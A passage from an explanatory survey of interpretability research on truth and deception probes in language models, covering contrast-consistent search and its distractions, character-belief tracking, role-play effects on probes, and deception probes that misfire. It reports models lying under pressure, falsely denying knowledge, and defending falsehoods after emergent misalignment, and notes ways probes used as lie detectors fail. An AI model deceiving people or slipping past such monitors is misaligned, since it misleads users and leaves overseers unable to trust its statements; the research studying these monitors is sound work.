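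The method starts by answering each yes-or-no question both ways. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a *contrast pair*, x⁺ and x⁻. The model reads both texts, and the researcher records its activation at the last token of each. The most obvious difference between them is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text and does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability p. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

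L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could get this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term is small only when one of the probabilities is close to zero. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for a pair has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. One that outputs 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25, and one that outputs 0.9 twice, which would make both answers true, has a loss of 1.45.

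The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better score. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers corrected for bias toward one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

The CCS experiments also included prompts that began with questions answered incorrectly, to mislead the models. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looked like early evidence that a probe could recover what a model had learned even when misleading text had influenced the model's output.

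### Alice's opinion of a film

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the consistency requirement perfectly. If a property h is 1 for some questions and 0 for others, a probe can output h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero whether h is the correct answer, a character's opinion or a coin toss. The proof shows only that such a probe exists. A linear probe might not be able to express it, and training might not find it, so they also ran experiments.

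The experiment used IMDb film reviews, and the task was to classify each one as positive or negative. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, gives the review, and adds either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The question "What do you think?" follows, and the prompt ends with "I think it is positive" in one half of the contrast pair and "I think it is negative" in the other. Because Alice's opinion is random, it matches the review's real sentiment half the time, so a probe that read her opinion perfectly would score 50% on the sentiment.

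Farquhar and colleagues trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points on their main model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They compared the probes with two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data, k-means clustering and principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most. Without Alice in the prompt, all three methods recovered the sentiment well. With Alice, all three predicted her opinion accurately and did badly on the sentiment. Ending each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, had a similar effect. Accuracy on the sentiment fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes identified the random word every time.

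T5-11B, an older Google model, gave similar results with Alice. In its instruction-tuned version, T5-FLAN-XXL, mentioning her opinion once had too little effect, so the researchers stated it five times in the prompt.

The sentiment was still there in the activations, and a probe trained with labels worked well. A plot for Chinchilla shows two large groups, one for each of Alice's opinions, with subgroups inside them for the sentiment. CCS had found the difference in Alice's opinion, which was the more prominent of the two.

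It's less clear that the probe found an opinion. Alice's word is the same in both halves of a contrast pair, but the loss requires the two halves to get opposite outputs. The halves differ in whether the final word agrees with hers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may only detect whether "positive" or "negative" appears twice, which wouldn't require the model to represent Alice as someone with a view. Also, according to the prompt, everyone copies her, so her answer is arguably the best prediction of what comes after "I think it is".

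Another of their experiments does not use the repeated word. The task is to choose the topic of a short text from two options. In the worked examples, Alice answers correctly unless the topic is a company, which she avoids naming because she opposes capitalism. She gives no opinion on the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla predicted the answer Alice would give, but the other two methods still found the real topic.

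However, this prompt ends with 'Alice says "Choice 1"' or 'Alice says "Choice 2"', so the probe is classifying a statement about what Alice says. A probe whose output matches Alice's opinion may be correct about that statement. Without labels, a method cannot distinguish this reading of "true" from the one the researcher intended.

### How much cluster normalisation repaired

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such distractions before training the probe. Suppose one number in the activations is +1 when the final word matches Alice's and −1 when it doesn't.

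| Alice's opinion | Text ending in "positive" | Text ending in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +1 | −1 |
| Negative | −1 | +1 |

Every pair gets opposite scores, which is the pattern CCS is designed to find. Subtracting the average of each column, as Burns and colleagues do, changes nothing because both averages are zero. *Cluster normalisation* sorts the pairs into groups and subtracts the averages within each group. If the groups correspond to Alice's two opinions, each row of the table has its own averages, and subtracting them leaves only zeros. The signal for the right answer remains because each group still contains both positive and negative reviews.

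To form the groups, Laurito and colleagues average the two activations in each pair. This cancels whatever is opposite in the two halves and keeps what they share, such as Alice's word. They note that the method depends on these averages containing no information about the right answer. That may not hold for film reviews, because both halves contain the same review. Its sentiment could also shape the groups, and then the normalisation would erase the signal the probe is meant to detect.

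In practice it helped CCS considerably. The table gives accuracy on the sentiment of reviews for Mistral-7B.

| Method | Random words | Random words, with clusters | Alice | Alice, with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| Principal component | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |
| Trained with labels | 94% | – | 85% | – |

With Alice's opinion in the prompt, the clusters closed almost three quarters of the gap between CCS and the probe trained with labels, but they barely improved the results from the principal component. Her opinion also had a weaker effect than Farquhar and colleagues had reported for Chinchilla. Most of the ordinary CCS probes for Mistral-7B were near chance on the sentiment, but only a few followed her opinion, so something else must have caused part of the failure. In other models, her opinion often did distract the probes.

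The experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice didn't replicate in Mistral-7B. No CCS probe matched her answers about companies, and most found the real topic. The model's own answers did follow hers, and their accuracy on texts about companies fell from 96% to 39%. CCS was meant to reveal this kind of separation, in which the real topic remains easy to find in the activations even when the output is wrong. Laurito and colleagues suspect that Chinchilla behaved differently because it is ten times larger.

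Cluster normalisation doesn't settle whose knowledge a probe finds, as the paper that introduced it acknowledges. In tests on claims that play on common misconceptions, CCS scored 66% when the prompt asked whether an answer was true, and 76% when it presented the judgments as those of a careful Professor Smith. With cluster normalisation, the scores were 65% and 76%. But CCS reached 73% when the prompt gave the professor's instructions without mentioning him, so most of the difference seems to come from the instructions and not from the character.

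### What the sentences before a claim do to a truth probe

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied another kind of context, measuring how truth probes react to a claim when other claims come before it. The prompt labels each earlier claim as correct or incorrect, so the experiment tests something close to commitment. It doesn't test whose belief a probe detects, because they avoided text about specific people.

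One dataset describes pictures that the model can't see. A typical premise is "Four children are playing in some water", followed by the hypothesis "The children are wet". The other dataset uses school science questions. A premise might be that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the hypothesis might be that its shortest day is in December. Some premises support the hypothesis and others contradict it. For each dataset, the table gives the average output of the most accurate logistic-regression probe in Llama 2 7B.

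| What the prompt says about the premise | Science, supported | Science, contradicted | Pictures, supported | Pictures, contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is correct | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| It is incorrect | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| No premise given | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

For the science questions, calling the premise incorrect removes most of its effect. The remaining effect could be reasonable, since the premises are true and the model may have learned them in training. The model has no such knowledge about the pictures, yet calling a description incorrect barely reduces its influence. An incorrect description may still be partly right, for example if three children are playing in the water rather than four, but that hardly justifies raising the probability so far. For the pictures, the probe responds mainly to the claim's presence and only a little to whether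 the text endorses it, so it comes close to treating a mentioned claim as an asserted one.

The training examples may be partly responsible, since these probes were trained only on premises that the prompt labeled correct. But probes trained without any premises did no better on the pictures. For supported hypotheses, the logistic-regression probe gave 0.67 after a correct description and 0.71 after an incorrect one.

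Irrelevant text also had a large effect. A string of random characters moved the output of the science probe trained without premises as far as a real premise did, and an unrelated sentence moved it 0.9 times as far. Training with premises cut both ratios to between 0.5 and 0.6. In another model, OLMo-7B, instruction tuning made the probes in later layers much more sensitive to whether the prompt called a premise correct or incorrect. This may mean that chat models track endorsement better than their base models do.

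Schouten and colleagues then took premises that the prompt called correct and pushed their activations toward "false" in layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B. The probe's output fell by up to about ten percentage points for hypotheses that the premise supported, and rose for hypotheses that it contradicted. So a claim's position along the truth direction affects the positions of later claims, as we would expect if the model inferred one from the other. However, this experiment still measured success by the probe's output, not the model's answers.

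A truth direction may respond to earlier sentences because of how it forms. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A network that estimates how reliable a text has been so far can better predict the rest. They trained small transformers on data with this pattern. The networks first memorised the facts and only much later developed a direction that separated true statements from false ones.

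The evidence from natural text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, pairs of events from the same article were both marked as certainly not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict. But a statement about an event that didn't happen can be true, as "nobody was injured" can be. The effect on an existing model is more convincing. In Llama 3 8B, putting two false sentences before a factual statement made the correct final word about 4.5 times less likely than putting two true ones there, and steering toward "true" generally made it more likely again.

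If Ravfogel and colleagues are right, a truth direction partly measures how reliable the text has been so far, which is nearly a property of the speaker. A reader would adjust that estimate when the speaker changes. The speaker never changes in their prompts, so we don't know whether quoting a liar would make the model rate the reporter's next sentence as less likely to be true.

### Noor's belief about the milk

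Researchers can show that a probe separates a character's belief from the facts only if the two sometimes disagree and both are labeled. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories that meet both conditions. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The model then reads a statement about what is in the pitcher.

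| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True according to Noor? | True in the story? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Oat milk | No | No |
| No | Almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | Oat milk | Yes | No |

Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the individual *attention heads* of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the units in each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true in the story. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time. For some heads, a single probe could sort statements into all four rows of the table.

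Whether Noor believes a statement depends on both whether she saw the swap and which milk the statement names, so a probe can't detect her belief from any single word. The facts are easier to detect. A probe could succeed by checking whether the statement names the replacement milk, because that is always what ends up in the pitcher. Zhu and colleagues interpret the probe for the facts as showing the model's own belief, but the model's only source for what is in the pitcher is the narrator. The probes may separate Noor's view from the narrator's without showing that the model has a third view of its own.

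They then steered the most informative attention heads toward "true according to the character, false in the story" and asked the models what characters believed. The last column counts the stories for which a model answered both versions correctly.

| Model | Character knows about the change | Character doesn't know | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
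| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering made Mistral much better at telling the two versions apart. DeepSeek improved on one version but got worse on the other, and the last column hardly changed. This suggests that steering mostly made DeepSeek more likely to treat characters as mistaken, whether or not they were. Steering in a random direction changed accuracy on the false-belief questions by at most two points.

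In Mistral, steering along the direction for the character's belief alone had almost no effect, but a direction that also weakened the signal for the facts worked. It carried over to questions about what a character would do next, raising accuracy on false-belief stories from 30% to 40%. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that distinguish perspectives in models that process both images and text, and adjusting these heads also improved answers.

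### Three lookbacks in a restaurant

These probes can recover a character's belief, but they don't show how the model connects it to the right character. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced that process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. Their stories follow a fixed pattern, such as Bob filling a bottle with beer and then Carla filling a cup with coffee, with neither seeing what the other does. They then ask the model what Carla believes the cup contains.

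The process depends on a mechanism called a *lookback*. The model places copies of a piece of information at two tokens. Attention at the later token can then find the earlier one by matching the copies, and retrieve whatever else is stored there. The model uses this mechanism up to three times.

1. **Binding lookback.** The model marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup, both "second", along with the drink's own mark. When the question names Carla and the cup, the model copies their marks to the end of the prompt, matches them with the copies at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink".
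2. **Answer lookback.** The end of the prompt now has a pointer to the second drink but not the word itself. The model matches the pointer with the mark at "coffee" and retrieves the word.
3. **Visibility lookback.** Suppose the question is what Carla believes the *bottle* contains. The right answer is "unknown", unless the story adds that Carla can observe Bob. In that case the model gives the added sentence a mark of its own. Later tokens use it to retrieve information about Bob, and the answer becomes "beer".

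The most striking evidence comes from copying activations between two stories. In the second story, Carla comes first and has tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the activation at the last token of this prompt into the model's run on the original story. When they did this after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", so the model had already retrieved the word by then. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. A pointer explains this result, because it pointed to the first drink in the second story, and the first drink in the original story is beer. The pattern held across 80 examples, all of which the model had answered correctly before the activation was copied.

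They tested the visibility step similarly. Copying activations from a story in which the character could see the other's actions changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. It was enough to copy the activations for the sentence about who sees whom in layers 10 to 23, or those for the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between those ranges, they had to copy both, as one would expect if a pointer in one place has to match an address in another. They are less sure what the model retrieves about Bob.

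Attribution requires linking information to people, and this mechanism does so by order of appearance. A probe for Carla's name in the activation at "coffee" could therefore miss a link that the model uses. The probes for black and white pieces in Othello had a similar problem. The restaurant stories also don't test false beliefs, since Carla may not know about the beer but nobody believes anything untrue. However, Prakash and colleagues found that the mechanism extends to BigToM, the collection that Noor's story comes from.

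### A colour, and whose colour it is

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used prompts in which a character's belief conflicts with the truth. The prompts state both Anna's belief that a cup is blue and the fact that it is red, in random order so that the last colour mentioned isn't a reliable cue. The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The researchers searched the activations at the point of answering for small parts that would change the completion when copied from one prompt to another.

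One such part holds the colour. Steele and colleagues identified it using only questions about beliefs, but copying it changed answers about reality 89 to 95% as effectively as it changed answers about beliefs, so it doesn't mark whether the colour is Anna's belief or a fact. Another part, which they call a *router*, determines whether the model reports the believed colour or the real one. Copying the router from an "Anna thinks" prompt into an "In fact" prompt switches the answer from the real colour to the believed one, without carrying over the first prompt's colour. The routers for belief and for reality lie in nearly perpendicular directions. The results held in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models with about 7 billion parameters, though only for a few sentence templates, mostly about colours.

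The same colour part also worked for beliefs that the text never states, such as when Carol sees Anna paint a cup blue but doesn't see Ben repaint it. Changing whom the character saw flipped the model's answer in 99% of these cases, but made almost no difference when the text stated the belief outright.

These models keep "Anna believes the cup is blue" separate from "the cup is blue", but a probe trained on the part that holds the colour would recover "blue" without showing that the belief is Anna's. A probe at the end of a prompt could read either the belief or the fact, depending on which one the preceding words select. This may have happened with the film reviews, where "I think it is" followed a statement that everyone copies Alice, although Steele and colleagues didn't test prompts of that kind. Labels for both perspectives, like those for Noor's milk, let a researcher check which one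 a probe has found. These labels still concern what a character believes, but a liar commits to a claim she doesn't believe, so finding a signal for commitment would require stories in which a character lies.

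## Truth probes when a model plays a role

When a user asks a chatbot to answer as Charles Darwin, the model may write "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" in its own turn, without quotation marks or "Darwin thought that". In Goffman's terms, the model is the animator and author of the sentence, but the position belongs to Darwin. A character's lines don't count as the model's own assertions, but the only thing that attributes this line to Darwin is an instruction that may be thousands of words back. A long conversation may not even contain such an instruction, because a model can take on a role gradually.

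Truth probes often give different readings when a model plays a role, and there are two main explanations. The probe may track what the current speaker believes, so its reading changes with the speaker, or the model's own estimate of what is true may have changed. The difference matters for using probes as lie detectors. If the probe tracks the speaker, the right answer may still be in the activations, and a better probe could find it. If the model's estimate has changed, the activations may no longer contain the right answer.

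### A probe that reverses during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked truth probes during role-play in Google's Gemma 3, mainly the 27-billion-parameter version. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and showed the model each question once with each answer. They then trained a linear probe to separate correct from incorrect answers using the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". Because the answer is already in the text, the probe can also score answers the model wouldn't have given.

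Their first probe failed an easy test in which they told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two example questions with wrong answers. The probe then scored wrong answers to new questions as more factual than right ones. It had apparently learned to detect the answer that fit the context, which is usually the true one. So they retrained it on questions with and without the opposite-day text, always labelling answers by whether they were factually correct.

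They summarize the probe's readings as a margin,

margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

where φ is the probe's score before the sigmoid and the sum runs over all the questions q. A question whose correct answer scores 3 and whose wrong answer scores −2 adds 5 to the margin. If those scores become −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3 instead.

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two conversations that Gemma hadn't written, presenting the chatbot's side as Gemma's own. In one, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In both, the margin for questions about the conversation's topic went from positive to negative, even with the retrained probe. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The table shows how often Gemma itself answered correctly.

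| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The probe's readings changed along with the model's answers, so the probe still classified the answers as factual, and someone monitoring it would have seen nothing wrong.

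The margin reversed in a similar way when Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma directly instead of replaying a script, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as they could. The change therefore doesn't depend on whether the model generated the words. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a weaker reversal, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

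The consciousness questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?", are harder to interpret because the answer depends on who "you" refers to. If the model is playing a conscious machine, that character has qualia (subjective experiences) and "yes" is the right answer for it, just as "my" in a mixed quotation refers to the person quoted. A probe's output could therefore reverse on this question without any change in what the probe detects about language models. Whether chakras have spiritual power doesn't depend on who is answering, so the chakras result is more informative.

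### Arguing both sides

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, one for and one against. After the first few turns, the margin swung with the side the model was voicing. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a deeper change in what the model knows or believes. It would be strange for a model to change its estimate every turn.

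The swings could also occur if the model gave too much weight to the latest argument, since each debater argues for its own side. One way to test this is to have a debater quote the other side's best argument to rebut it. If the margin moved toward the quoted argument's side, the model would be responding to the argument's content, whoever was speaking.

Two further experiments fit the role-play explanation. When Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the model criticizes its earlier replies, the margin moved back toward the correct answers, though not all the way. In the other experiment, the user asks for a science-fiction story and the model writes one. A story about a civilization inside the sun barely changed the margin for questions about it. A story about a conscious language model with the tested model's name changed the margin somewhat more,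 but much less than the earlier conversations did.

So Gemma seems to treat a claim inside a story differently from a claim it appears to have made as a participant. This resembles the distinction between mentioning words and using them. But each story filled a single reply, while the chatbot in the conversations made claims over many turns. A story told over many turns would be a fairer comparison.

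Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering the model with a separate direction, which they fitted at the point just before the model answers. Without a conversation, steering pushed the model toward "yes". After the chakras conversation, it pushed answers about chakras toward "no", but after the consciousness conversation it had roughly the same effect as without a conversation.

### What Darwin would have believed

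In those conversations, the role and the false claims appeared together. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, separated them by comparing two kinds of falsehood. *Era-believed* claims are false today, but the character would have accepted them, as Darwin would have accepted the aether. *Era-false* claims are on similar topics, but the character would have known they were false. If a role only makes a model more tolerant of falsehood in general, the truth probe's scores for both kinds should shift together.

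They used ten historical figures and five invented character types, such as an Athenian chronicler, with 120 claims of each kind per character. The main model was Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a truth probe on ordinary statements outside any role, then placed each claim in the user's turn and read the activation at its last token. The table shows the average change in the probe's score when a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a chat) assigned the role.

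| Claim | True today? | Would the character accept it? | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era-true | Yes | Yes | −1.61 |
| Modern fact | Yes | No, it came later | −1.73 |
| Era-believed | No | Yes | −0.91 |
| Era-false | No | No | −1.88 |

All the scores fell, perhaps because the surrounding text had changed, so the differences between kinds of claim are more informative. Scores for era-believed claims fell 0.97 less than scores for era-false ones, as we would expect if the probe partly followed Darwin's view. If it did, scores for modern facts, which Darwin didn't know, should also have fallen much further than scores for era-true claims, but the difference was only 0.12. In a separate test, scores for truths that Darwin's contemporaries would have rejected didn't fall significantly further.

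Some of this protection may come from the prompt's general historical flavour. In another version, Sturgeon and colleagues replaced the instructions with 32 biographical questions and answers that never named the character. Era-believed claims then fell 0.88 less than era-false ones. The difference was 0.67 with facts from other characters' lives and 0.33 with neutral encyclopedia facts. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right character gave a positive difference.

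Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play is shallow, and the behaviour of models they fine-tuned on 300 in-character answers supports this. After the model stated a claim in character, they replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned Llama stood by era-believed claims only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for era-true ones. It often took the claim back while still talking like the character. Fine-tuning had raised era-believed claims by only 0.05 on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

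Heavier training had larger effects. *Open Character Training* teaches a model to prefer replies that fit a written description of a character, then trains it further on the character's reflections about itself. After this training, Llama defended claims believed in the character's era 62% of the time and denied modern facts far more often than before. The probe's scores also moved further toward the character's view. *Emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training on something like bad medical advice makes a model misbehave much more broadly, raised the probe's scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. The model defended 56% of the false claims in that test and used them in later reasoning 82% of the time. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because denying an atrocity isn't much like believing in the aether, but this is the best evidence that a model's own estimate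 of what is true can change.

Because each claim appeared in the user's turn, the probe could only show how a model playing Darwin processed someone else's statement. Sturgeon and colleagues found similar results with the claims in the model's turn, but the model still hadn't chosen to make them, which leaves open how it processes its own assertions.

### Claims on which the speakers disagree today

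Roles seem to matter more for claims that people still dispute than for Darwin's errors, which are settled and explained at length in a modern model's training data. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and applied a truth probe trained on uncontroversial statements with no role. The probe remained accurate on ordinary facts. But for political claims that the researchers expected liberals to endorse, the median probability it gave to "true" was 86% without a role, 98% in the liberal role and well below 50% in the conservative one.

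These probe readings follow the assigned speaker more closely than those of Sturgeon and colleagues. They also come from the last token before the model replies, where the activation may already reflect the model's upcoming answer. Even when the model played a conservative, the probe rated many conservative claims as untrue. This matched the model's behaviour, since it rarely denied climate change in that role.

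Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that a role changes how concepts relate to each other inside the model. In the liberal role, words whose activations leaned toward "liberal" also leaned toward "good", and in the conservative role this relationship reversed. If these relationships shift, a fixed probe may measure something slightly different, so its reading could change for reasons other than the speaker's view or the model's own estimate of the truth. The probe stays accurate on ordinary facts, which limits how large this effect can be but doesn't rule it out for political claims.

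### Harmless fiction and honest spokespeople

Deception probes fail differently, by flagging roles in which nobody is being deceived. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examined a standard deception probe in Gemma 2 9B. Each factual statement in the probe's training data appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases. Training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't just learn whether the statement is true.

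The researchers found that this probe flagged many innocent pieces of fiction, which is less surprising given how they made it. Both instructions tell the model to pretend, and the researchers put the same statement in the model's turn after each one, so the probe could learn only what sort of character is speaking.

Natarajan and colleagues also give an example of the opposite problem. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe marks the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

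They then trained probes with more specific instructions, covering 16 types of deception such as bluffing, concealment and outright lying. The outright-lie probe correctly marked the Boeing answer as honest. On a dataset of lies told under pressure, the standard probe ranked a lie above an honest answer only 37% of the time, worse than guessing, while a probe aimed at dishonesty under pressure reached 70%. Across ten datasets, the average score rose from 0.69 to 0.80 with the best specific probe for each. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so 0.80 is an upper bound. The best single probe they could pick in advance reached 0.72. These scores measure lie detection, so a probe could improve on them and still flag fiction.

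### Right and wrong answers from the same character

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues came closest to separating the speaker's view from the model's. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. For each of 1,486 questions, they collected a correct answer from the ordinary assistant and a wrong one from the character.

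Most existing probes separated the two sets of answers well. But the instructions differed too, so a probe could succeed by noticing that a flat-earther was speaking. The researchers therefore put both answers after the same character's instructions. They also built three tests to find out what the probes were responding to. One checks whether a probe merely prefers likely text, and the other two work as follows:

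- **Nora's belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The instructions say that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
- **Format.** The model has to put its answer in square brackets. The right answer to a sum appears in round brackets, and a wrong answer appears in the required square ones.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe always ranks false answers above true ones.

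| What the probe learned from | Different instructions | Same character's instructions | Nora's belief | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
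| Facts, including answers that break instructions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probe in the second row is similar to the one that gave the wrong result for the Boeing spokesperson. It no longer separates the flat-earther's falsehoods from the truth when the character's instructions are the same for both answers.

If these probes followed the speaker's beliefs, they should have scored near 0 on Nora's arithmetic, but none of the five did. The test that reversed the first four was the format test, in which no character believes anything. Probes that seem to track a character's beliefs may therefore often be tracking whether the model is following its instructions.

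The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Its training data include questions where the instructions demand the wrong answer but the labels follow the facts. It scored at least 0.90 on the character answers in all three models. So a model playing a flat-earther still carries a readable signal of what it would say as the ordinary assistant. The probe did worst on fictional characters, such as a British wizard and a Star Trek citizen, perhaps because the models' training data contain so much text in which their claims are true.

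Instruction-following doesn't explain every failure. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the Nora, format and likely-text tests, but only 0.17 when instructions for the same fully developed character came before both answers. Something about that character affected the probe in a way that the one-line description of Nora didn't.

In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found a similar confusion between a role and its typical wording. They computed directions from the difference between a model's average activations when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones. When models falsely denied knowing an answer, these directions mostly responded to the words of the denial. Among replies that all read "I do not know the answer", the main directions did no better than random ones in Llama.

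They built another direction by having the model give the same denial after questions it could answer and questions nobody could. This direction separated false denials from identically worded honest ones in two of four models, and narrowly in a third. In those models, the knowledge was apparently still readable while the model denied having it. However, the two sets of questions also differed in topic and form, and a classifier given only their text could tell them apart 95% of the time.

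### Telling a new speaker from a new estimate

A short role set up by an instruction probably doesn't change the model's own estimate of what is true. The best probe can still find the right answer, and Sturgeon and colleagues' fine-tuned characters abandoned their errors when challenged. The evidence on whether probes follow the speaker's view is mixed. The results from the debate and the political roles suggest that they do, but Nora's arithmetic and the modern facts that Darwin couldn't have known count against it. The answer may depend on the probe, because activations can hold a character's view and the facts at the same time, as Noor's milk and Anna's cup showed, and a probe's training examples influence which of the two it reads.

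Truth probes are harder to judge in long conversations. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe on opposite-day answers, much as von Klinski and colleagues used answers that break instructions, but its output still reversed in long conversations. The difference between the two results could come from conversation length, topic, or the token each probe reads.

Heavy training also makes truth probes harder to interpret. When a model becomes emergently misaligned, the training may have changed its estimate of what is true, or it may have given the model a new default character. Asking the model to play a careful historian would help tell these apart, because the probe's old readings might return if the earlier estimate is still there.

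Three changes to these experiments would give the explanations a chance to disagree:

| Change | If the probe follows the speaker | If the model's estimate has moved |
|---|---|---|
| The model drops the role | The score returns to its starting point | The score stays where it was |
| The character quotes an opponent, then rejects the claim | The score stays with the character's view | The score doesn't depend on who is speaking |
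| The model does an unrelated task, out of role, that depends on the claim | It relies on the fact | It relies on the character's error |

The self-criticism at the end of the chakras conversation is a rough version of the first test, but the partial recovery doesn't fit either prediction well. The model may have stayed partly in the role while criticizing it, or its estimate may have changed slightly. Running von Klinski and colleagues' probe on the same conversation could help decide between these explanations, since correct readings throughout would mean that the model had kept its original estimate.

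## Who is speaking: role tags, writing style and internal role representations

When a model plays Darwin, nothing next to the sentence about the aether marks it as his. Chats do have explicit role tags, but these label whole turns rather than individual sentences. A model whose activations tracked these tags would have at least a rough attribution signal that doesn't depend on wording.

### What a role tag is meant to convey

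Early language models had no role labels and simply continued whatever text they received. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives the example of a model that responds to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?", as if it were writing a worksheet. People worked around this by typing labels such as "User" and "Assistant" into the prompt. Developers later replaced the typed labels with special tokens that software inserts, and they added roles as needed.

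| Tag | Where the text comes from | How the model should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Whoever deploys the model | As standing instructions that outrank the user's |
| User | The person in the chat | As requests to answer, some of them possibly hostile |
| Tool | A web page, file or program | As information to use but never to obey |
| Reasoning | The model, before it replies | As its own working notes, to trust and act on |
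| Assistant | The model's replies | As its own earlier words, which also set the persona |

Each role tag indicates who produced a text and how much authority it has. It also affects what kind of text should come next, since reasoning can be messy but a reply should be tidy.

Role tags are of limited use for attribution because they record only how text entered the conversation. If a user pastes in an article that quotes a minister, the user's question, the reporter's prose and the minister's claim all sit under one user tag. The tag identifies something like Goffman's animator, the one who puts the words into the conversation, but not who composed them or who is committed to them.

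### Probes trained on tags alone

A probe trained on ordinary chats might not show whether a model registers the role tags, because it could succeed by recognising style alone. User text tends to contain questions, and reasoning text tends to sound like reasoning.

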